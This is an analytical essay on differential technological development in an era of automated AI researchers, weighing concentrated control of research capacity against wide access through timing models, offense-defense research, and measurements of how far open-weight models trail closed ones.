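# Who should hold automated researchers: steering the order of technologies versus spreading access

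## What automated researchers change about choosing the order of technologies

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them, so that the protective ones come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and restated it as a principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It began as advice for governments and foundations, which can fund one field over another and then wait years for the effect. In 2026 people began using AI systems to solve, often in hours, research problems that had resisted specialists for decades. Whoever directs such systems can influence which technologies arrive first, so research priorities now depend on who holds them.

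### Why the order matters

Bostrom conjectures that unless research effectively stops, humanity will sooner or later obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, nobody can refuse a dangerous technology forever, but people can still influence when it arrives. The order matters because some technologies lower the risk from others. One of Bostrom's examples is superintelligent machines and advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence as well. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could help manage the dangers of nanotechnology, so humanity faces only one of the two hazards unaided. Bostrom's principle is therefore to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies.

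In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett and colleagues turned the principle into something a research funder could apply. They consider how technologies interact when asking which ones to advance or delay. A safety technology makes a hazardous technology less dangerous in itself, a defensive technology blocks the harm, and a substitute gives the same benefit at lower risk. As a precedent, they cite governments favoring low-emission energy over fossil fuels.

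Post-quantum encryption is a good example of a protective technology that should precede a dangerous one. Much of the encryption behind websites, bank logins and private messages depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum algorithms use different problems, which as far as anyone knows a quantum computer cannot solve quickly. An attacker who gets a code-breaking machine before the world has switched could read whatever still uses the old algorithms, including traffic recorded years earlier. The US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and two years later operators were still switching. This deployment lag, the time between inventing a protective technology and using it widely enough to protect people, can cancel out the benefit of inventing it early.

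In December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts quoted by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to replace their current encryption quickly. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed a faster transition, Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. People had planned the switch around the arrival of quantum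 computers, and AI research has now added a second, less predictable deadline.

### What an automated researcher does

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks in any field, from proposing ideas to running and checking experiments, with little human help. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term, "AI R&D automation", for any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI itself. That term includes a programmer's use of a coding assistant, which has too little autonomy to be an automated researcher, and excludes automated research in mathematics and biology.

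OpenAI's mathematics release of October 6, 2026 suggests how little help an automated researcher can need. OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The October release contained 372 results by Aaronson's count (2026, *The Mathocalypse*), most of them produced by a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If that average leaves out failed attempts, the true figure per solved problem is higher, though still tiny compared with a mathematician's career.

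Mathematics is a favorable case for automated researchers because a proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it step by step once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. Vaccines and batteries need physical trials, which take time however fast the ideas come, so the pace of October 2026 may not carry over to every field.

Automated research also depends on computing power, because someone with an excellent model and few chips can do only a little research with it. *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the goals that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Research capacity therefore means the total research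 someone can do in a given time with their automated researchers, computing power and staff.

Steering means influencing the order in which technologies arrive by choosing which ones to research. A foundation that wanted more work on vaccines used to have to persuade scientists to change fields, or pay to train new ones. Whoever holds automated researchers can move them to a different subject by changing their instructions. This makes both protective and dangerous work much easier to accelerate.

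### A laboratory's proof and three academics' algorithm

Two mathematical results of autumn 2026 show how much depends on who steers. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about how hard it is to find even rough solutions. In a large system of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns, some choice of values may satisfy 99% of the equations. Khot conjectured that even then, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing slightly better than the standard approximation technique is NP-hard too.

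Outsiders first heard of OpenAI's proof as a rumor. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that on September 11 friends began texting Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture at MIT, to say that the company had a proof and that he should publish anything he had. Three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own. OpenAI published its proof on October 6, with a version that Lean could check. Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, though she had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She studied it for weeks with Khot, Minzer and other colleagues, and with OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra, before explaining the construction in a public lecture in early November.

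OpenAI chose which problems to attempt, when to publish and how much to disclose. It took advice from an independent group of mathematicians and shared ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing costs and statistics on attempted problems. Outsiders could check the proof but could not use the model on their own questions, because OpenAI had not released it.

The other result came from three academics, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) on November 23. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method finds one without making random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier researchers had reached that speed with randomness and had come very close without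 it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", the publicly available model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

OpenAI built the models behind both results. It picked its targets in October, and Khanna, Putterman and Song picked theirs in November. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on a related problem, contains two theorems based on ideas developed in discussions with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

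There are also cases in between, where a lab chooses which outsiders can use its model and the outsiders choose the problem. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum speedups that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The startup obtained the proof by running its own research software on an internal Claude model that Anthropic had let it use but had not released to the public.

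### Four ways to hold the capacity

A developer can keep a model internal, limit access to vetted users, sell access to the public, or publish open weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

| Form | Who sets the agenda | Who can see the work | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | The laboratory | The laboratory; outsiders see what it publishes | The laboratory |
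| Vetted access | Approved users, within agreed terms | Those users and the laboratory | The laboratory, user by user |
| Paid access | Any customer, except where the laboratory blocks a subject | The customer; the laboratory can monitor use | The laboratory, for one customer or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Only the user | Nobody |

Internal use is the hardest for the public to follow. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Outsiders rely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies" to learn about this. Faster research could also widen the gap between the systems the public can buy and those companies have internally.

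When a laboratory sells access, customers choose the research questions, but the laboratory can still refuse requests, such as those about pathogens, and close accounts. It cannot take back what a customer has already learned. If OpenAI switched off 6.2 Astra tomorrow, the spanning-tree algorithm would remain in print. Vetted access gives a laboratory more say over who learns what. It is also the starting point for graded access, in which vetted users get a capability first and others get it later or in weaker form. Releasing a model's weights ends the laboratory's power to refuse requests, because users can strip out the built-in refusals. A laboratory's control over any capability therefore lasts only as long as its lead over rivals or open-weight models.

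A company usually holds its capacity in several of these forms at once. In October, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra while keeping a stronger model to itself. In practice, the decision is which model goes to whom, and when.

### Why control and access pull apart

The difficulty follows in a few steps:

1. A protective technology helps only if people have it in use before the dangerous one arrives.
2. Speeding up protective work may not be enough, because others can point similar systems at the dangerous work. Someone may have to hold that work back.
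3. Holding it back causes a real delay only if everyone who could do the work holds back.
4. Agreement of that kind is easier among few holders, which is a reason to keep research capacity in few hands.
5. Those few may steer badly, or for their own benefit, and outsiders will struggle to notice or correct them.
6. Wide access avoids that danger and puts more people to work on protection, but it leaves nobody able to set the order.

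Step 3 is demanding even with two holders. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture in complexity theory, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. If Anthropic had kept its proof secret, the world might have waited only a few hours longer for one. OpenAI may have hurried out a finished proof because Anthropic had published, but even then Anthropic's secrecy would have delayed the result very little.

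The encryption scare led to an attempt to hold research back. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown of AI cryptography research on the laboratories and had proposed rules for future work. Soghoian, who writes on privacy and cybersecurity, thinks such a ban is unwise and will not work. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concluded from the same week that some AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. That conclusion is more favorable to concentration. Both could be right, because a lead may provide time that a ban then wastes, since the NSA has no authority over a laboratory in China or over a model that people have already downloaded.

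Three camps respond to the difficulty differently. Centralizers want one project, or very few, to develop or control the most capable AI. They expect that only a small group with a secure lead can delay dangerous work until protection is in place.

Defensive accelerationists want to speed up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power, a program that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls d/acc. They support wide access because they expect many independent developers to build and spread defenses faster than a central project would.

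Advocates of distributing power want to spread access to advanced AI mainly so that no person or group can dominate the rest. This reason would still hold if a central project were better at building defenses.

The two camps that favor wide access can therefore disagree about a particular capability. The case for defensive accelerationism (d/acc) depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to cause harm with the available technology compared with preventing it. So its supporters have grounds to restrict a tool that helps attackers far more than defenders. Advocates of distributing power would first want to know who would still have the tool after it was restricted.

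Anyone choosing among these arrangements should first ask whether achieving the wanted order requires control at all, because the case for concentration is much weaker if an early push on the protective technology is enough. If control is needed, the next questions are who has the capacity now, how long their lead will last, and whether they can steer well and will want to. The last question is what each arrangement risks if one of the earlier answers is wrong.

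## Working out whether an order needs central control

The argument for putting research capacity in few hands has four premises:

1. People can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous.
2. If nobody steers, somebody will develop them anyway.
3. Defenses against them will come too late.
4. Only concentrating research capacity can prevent this.

The conclusion follows for a particular technology only if all four conditions are true of it. The argument may therefore justify restricting one capability to a few actors without justifying the same restriction for AI research in general.

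### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The fear behind the argument is that ordinary scientific progress could eventually destroy civilization. The best-known version is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

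Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and he thinks humanity was lucky that this is so. In the imagined history, secrecy would fail because other physicists would soon make the same discovery, and governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass and metal.

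Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

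The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage with guns, poison, germs or hacking. That is a fair reason to doubt that the danger is growing steadily, but a weaker reason to doubt that a sudden discovery could create it, which is what Bostrom fears.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and concentrating research capacity would help with some more than others. It would help most where a technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals, because fewer people could get hold of the technology. Where a technology rewards a powerful state for striking first, the few holders are the danger. Where millions of people each do slight damage, as with greenhouse gases, the harm comes from everyday use, long after the research is over. The fourth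 kind is an unforeseen accident, such as a physics experiment that starts an unstoppable reaction. A single careful laboratory could run that experiment too, though it would be under less pressure to hurry.

### Recognizing a dangerous technology in advance

Nobody can choose the order of technologies if each one is a complete surprise. Bostrom accepts this. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball's color stands for how harmful the technology is. To allow for some foresight, the balls would need different textures that give some clue to their color. Some would also be tied together with string, so that pulling one out drags others along. He thinks people clearly should not work on bioweapons, or on laser methods of enriching uranium that would make bombs easier to build. He also thinks they should think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines,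 and should boost tools that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programs.

Experts can misjudge a hazard even when they are looking for it. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

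Holding a technology back also means telling people what to avoid. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade other physicists not to publish on it. As Bostrom points out, convincing people in such a case requires explaining the danger, which spreads the idea. US agencies faced a similar choice in December 2026, when they warned that AI discoveries affected some encryption in use without naming the systems. A developer that does all the relevant research itself can drop a line of work without explaining why to anyone outside. This is an advantage of concentration, but it means outsiders cannot check the reason.

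People can often recognize a dangerous goal, such as making a virus more transmissible, but general methods are harder to classify. Attackers and defenders both want a tool that finds errors in software, so a list of forbidden goals would not cover it, and banning the method would also deprive defenders of it.

### Whether somebody will develop it anyway

The more people who can cause a disaster, the more likely it is that one of them will. Suppose each actor independently has a 1% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That risk is 4.9% with 5 actors, 39.5% with 50 and 99.3% with 500. Defenses that stopped 90% of attempts would still leave a 39.4% risk from 500 actors. They would have to stop 99% to make the risk from 500 actors as low as the risk from 5 without any defenses.

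Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, does a version of this calculation over time. If *E* people or groups can each end civilization, and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, the median time to disaster is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. For nuclear weapons he puts *E* at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future biological weapon he uses a stand-in, the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If *P* were one in ten million for each of them, the median would be 39 years. The stand-in is crude, because publishing on genetics takes far less than making a weapon and spreading it. Sotos counts only people who could do both, and notes that good defenses would reduce their number.

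Both calculations assume that the actors' outcomes are independent of one another. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the dangerous technology can work. If it can, each actor has a 2% chance of causing a disaster; otherwise nobody can cause one. The average is still 1% per actor. With 5 actors the risk barely changes, at 4.8%, but with 500 it is 50% instead of 99.3%, because every actor's outcome depends on the same unknown fact. Actors also react to one another. A near miss might lead governments to tighten the rules, or it might inspire imitators. The calculation also ignores that some of the 500 would be building defenses or reporting suspicious behavior.

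It also treats all actors as equally capable, so 5 governments count the same as 5 hobbyists. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model a biological attack as a chain of steps, each of which an actor may fail. When the chain is long, powerful actors are the most likely source of an attack, even though there are far fewer of them. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. So if AI removes steps, the number of people with access matters more.

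Well-meaning people can also cause disasters. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which any member can take some step alone and everyone honestly tries to judge whether it would do good. The step is taken if even the most optimistic member thinks it would. Each person's estimate is the step's true value *V* plus a random error. If the step is harmful (*V* < 0), the probability that one person wrongly thinks it beneficial is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*. The probability that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as in the many-actors calculation.

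If a step's harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates of its value (one standard deviation, with errors that follow a bell curve), one person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With 4 people, at least one would go ahead about half the time, and with 20 people, about 97% of the time. These figures also assume that people's errors are independent, which may overstate the risk. Researchers who rely on the same few AI models may make the same errors, so extra people would add less risk, but a second opinion would also be less useful.

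Bostrom and colleagues recommend several remedies that need no central controller. People can pool their evidence, take a majority vote or defer to existing laws. They can also require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, someone who knows that three others could take the same step should act only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss the dangers. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, they agreed on guidelines for resuming. Such remedies work among people who can find one another and want to do good. An AI company's customers are much harder to assemble than those microbiologists were, and some of them may not want to do good.

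There is also a case for leaving people free to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history on balance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage independent action, so a rule against it would slow progress in nearly every area. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that the harms there are well understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

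In the paper's model, the curse also applies to restraint. Any one laboratory can spoil a moratorium that needs everyone's cooperation.

### Whether defenses come too late

A simple model shows how much a steerer, meaning whoever directs a share of the world's research capacity, would need to hold for defense to come first. All the numbers are invented:

- The world can do 100 units of research a year.
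- The steerer holds a share *k* of that capacity and spends half of it on defense and none on offense.
- Everyone else spends 10% of their capacity on defense and 10% on offense.
- Offense takes 30 units of research. Defense takes 60, plus a deployment lag of half a year.

Offense arrives after 3/(1 − *k*) years, and defense is in use after 60/(10 + 40*k*) + 0.5 years.

| World capacity (units a year) | Steerer's share *k* | Offense arrives (years) | Defense in use (years) |
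|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 3.83 |
| 100 | 0.2, with outsiders spending 15% on defense | 3.75 | 3.23 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 30.00 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

With 90% of the capacity, the steerer wins by 28 years. With 20%, it loses by about a month, but it wins by half a year if outsiders raise their defensive share from 10% to 15%. Raising *k* to 0.25 instead would give the steerer about the same lead, so in this case a modest subsidy for defensive research can substitute for extra control.

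The share the steerer needs rises as research capacity grows. Ten times the capacity cuts the research time to a tenth but leaves the half-year lag unchanged, which raises the necessary share from about 0.21 to about 0.56. With a hundred times the capacity, it reaches about 0.94. This is the model's strongest support for central control, because automated researchers could multiply capacity without making hospitals, factories or network operators any faster. However, at ten times the capacity, cutting the lag from six months to three lowers the necessary share from about 0.56 to about 0.38.

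The values of *k* in the model are not estimates of how much capacity any company or government holds. The model also assumes that a steerer would choose well and that outsiders share all their results. Suppose instead that the outsiders in the original case with *k* = 0.2 are eight equal groups that share nothing with one another. Each does 1 unit of offensive research a year, so offense takes 30 years, while the steerer has a defense in use after 6.5 years without any help. Keeping offensive results unpublished can therefore protect people even where nobody controls research capacity, as long as no single group can finish the work quickly.

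The fixed figures of 30 and 60 units don't show whether defense gets easier or harder as both sides do more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but twice the money would extend the wall along the whole border.

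Their cyberattack model concerns undiscovered software flaws. If a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws left, provided neither side finds more than *N*. In a program with 10 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 left if each side finds 2. This number peaks at 2.5 if each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 if each finds 8 and to zero if each finds all 10.

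In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, growing investment by both sides eventually favors the defender if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point stops attacks there. They doubt that missile defense meets the first condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, on average one of 10 missiles will hit, or ten of 100. The interceptors would probably interfere with one another if the ship fired enough to block every path.

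Applied to software, the model suggests that better automated researchers should eventually help defenders. But the model leaves out the time people need to repair flaws and assumes that no new ones appear. According to the October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one AI system in a US government competition found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61% of them all. Suppose an attacker with an equally good tool independently found 77%. If the defender fixed every flaw it found, the attacker would be left with about 18% of all the flaws. If the defender fixed only 61%, the attacker would be left with about 30%.

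*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a company's network in which new flaws keep appearing and staff can fix only so many at a time. Once AI finds flaws faster than staff can fix them, the backlog grows and attackers spread more easily from one system to the next. In a simulation with discovery running eight times faster, doubling repair capacity cut the share of systems compromised, weighted by importance, to 0.66, compared with 0.83 when only the barriers between systems were tightened. Doing both brought it to 0.62, which is still most of the network. The simulation's parameters do not come from real companies, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

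The slowest step for defenders can also be finding flaws. In a numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up both attacks and patching, but defenders find flaws too slowly and the number of successful attacks grows without limit. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example in which AI quadruples the speed of attacks, and successful attacks rise disproportionately when defenders don't have AI. Restricting AI to a few laboratories would put other defenders in that position if attackers obtained it some other way.

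Outside software, opinions differ on whether defense can keep up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic, arguing that defenses would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction and that deterrence cannot fill the gaps. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be badly upset with predictions of peak oil, which were partly right about prices and wrong about collapse. The comparison is encouraging only where there is time to adjust. People had decades to respond to expensive oil, but in the timing model at high speed, offense arrives within months.

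Partial progress on defense can even make relations between states worse. In the model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because arms are then expensive and wars are large. A big offensive advantage makes war likely but also shorter and less damaging. This result concerns armies, and it is no reason to worry less about weapons that could kill billions.

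### Whether only concentration would prevent it

In the timing model, persuasion can stop being enough when research speeds up. At the original speed, a steerer with a fifth of world capacity can get defense in place first with a little help from outsiders. At ten times that speed, offense arrives in less than half a year whenever *k* is below 0.4, before any defense can get through the deployment lag. Extra defensive research can't help then, so somebody has to do less offensive research or shorten the lag.

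Offensive research can be reduced by agreement as well as by concentration. With ten times the capacity and *k* still at 0.2, defense would come first if outsiders agreed to cut their offensive share from 10% to below 4.5%. Such an agreement would be hard to keep. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to develop at a limited pace, and finds that the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the more it gains by cheating, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outside inspection of internal models would therefore make an agreement easier to keep.

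Having few developers doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that share a risk of disaster, which grows as the most advanced technology improves. Each firm still profits from being ahead of the others, so together they go further than they should. Supporters of central control can answer that this is a reason to have one project instead of a few, but a single project avoids the race only if it is too far ahead for anyone else to compete.

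A narrower option is to control one scarce ingredient without restricting research. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Governments already largely control enriched uranium in a similar way. This option works only when the ingredient is scarce, so it would not have worked against the glass-and-battery bomb.

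Bostrom asks for much more than concentrated research to deal with the dangers that remain. He thinks a general solution would require constant surveillance and policing good enough to stop almost any individual, along with global governance strong enough to bind states. One dominant superpower could in theory supply all of this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) might acquire that much power without anyone planning it. Buterin objects, in the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, that many people would try to seize control of such a system for their own ends.

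If defending against a technology is permanently harder than attacking with it, getting the order right only postpones the problem. The controls would then have to last indefinitely, which is much more demanding than holding a lead for a few years while others build defenses.

### Software flaws and engineered pathogens

Software flaws and engineered pathogens both worry people who want to control AI research, but they differ on nearly every premise.

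| Premise | Software flaws | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognize the danger in advance | Poorly: attack and defense begin with the same search | Partly: the dangerous goals are clear, but medicine uses many of the same methods |
| Somebody will do it anyway | Yes, many already do | Uncertain: attacks have been rare, and technical difficulty may be the reason |
| Defenses come too late | Depends on how fast people install repairs | Probably, for vaccines against a new pathogen |
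| Only concentration would prevent it | No: attackers have other tools, and defenders need wide access | No, but delay and control of DNA synthesis would help |

In software, the people who most need the new capability are spread across thousands of companies and volunteer projects. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how AI makes it easier to find flaws and write reports about them, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software have no more time than before to check the reports and ship repairs. Giving research capacity to one project would not supply that labor. Money for maintainers and automatic patching would address the shortage directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders in critical sectors are also slow to adopt AI tools because they lack standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers can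 do without such checks. A head start for defenders could still help, provided they can use it to install repairs.

With pathogens, the main uncertainty is how many people would attack if they could. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that large numbers would, and that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically hard. If so, AI that removes the technical obstacles would do great harm, and the many-actors calculation fully applies. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. But this evidence comes from a handful of groups, so nobody knows whether there are dozens of willing attackers or thousands.

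Garfinkel and Dafoe list pathogens as a case for future work. Judged by the conditions in their paper, pathogens look worse for defenders than software does. A vaccine protects people against one pathogen or a family of them, and an attacker can choose another. A single gap can also be enough, because an infection spreads by itself, whereas an attacker who breaks into one company often gets no further. Measures that work against many pathogens, such as filtering indoor air, come closest to covering every point of attack, and people can install them before anyone knows which pathogen to expect.

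Everyone can recognize the danger of code-breaking, and several states would pursue it whatever others did, but the defense, post-quantum encryption, already exists. In the timing model, the 60 units of defensive research would already be complete, and only the lag would remain. Holding back code-breaking research could give operators more time to switch to the new encryption, but further research on defense would add little. The useful work is installation, which thousands of separate organizations have to do themselves.

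Engineered pathogens therefore come closest to justifying central control, but even they don't justify putting research capacity in general in few hands. Developers could withhold the capabilities that help someone design or produce a pathogen and leave the rest of biology open. Screening DNA orders would slow down attackers who got those capabilities anyway.

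## Measuring who holds the capacity and how long a lead lasts

Withholding a capability protects people only while nobody else has an equally good system. Anyone who proposes a restriction, even a narrow one on designing pathogens, therefore needs to know how much of the world's research capacity the steerer holds and how long its lead will last. The timing model took the share *k* as given, but no laboratory publishes enough to calculate it. Outsiders have to estimate it from capability tests, computing power, news about unreleased models and what laboratories report about their own use of AI.

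### The gap between closed and open models

Leads over open-weight models are the easiest to measure, because anyone can test both sides. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the release of its weights and the first publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that had scored at least as high on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

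These lags change constantly. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it increased by one day each day after that. Among earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, finds a longer lag using its own index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, roughly the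 difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Both methods measure how long ago a closed model reached the open model's level, not how much better the best closed model is today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

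The size of the measured lead also depends on the index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported an Artificial Analysis score of 55 for Kimi in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. These scores may understate the lead, because Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Epoch AI's own estimate of the lead may be too short for the same reason.

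Estimates for earlier years also vary. On the tests chosen by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released it. They matched GPT-4o about seven months after its release. Epoch AI's average lag for the same period is three months.

Anyone restricting a particular capability should look at how far open models trail the frontier in that capability. The gap seems to be wider in hacking than on the general indexes. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that the best open models were four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October.

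### Models that the public cannot use

These comparisons leave out the systems that laboratories keep for themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release.

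In its August risk report, Anthropic described one such model, an internal system called "Model 2". The company did not plan to release it, and it appeared stronger than Mythos, Anthropic's top model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialized Model 2 for internal work, or may worry that releasing it would cause harm or speed up other developers.

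Outsiders can only guess how many months such models add to the lead, because a model that never goes on sale has no release date to count from. Mills reports that employees at both companies are also debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal. If the companies did, the best public closed model would stop improving, and open models would appear to catch up even if the real lead were growing.

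### Computing power and automated work inside laboratories

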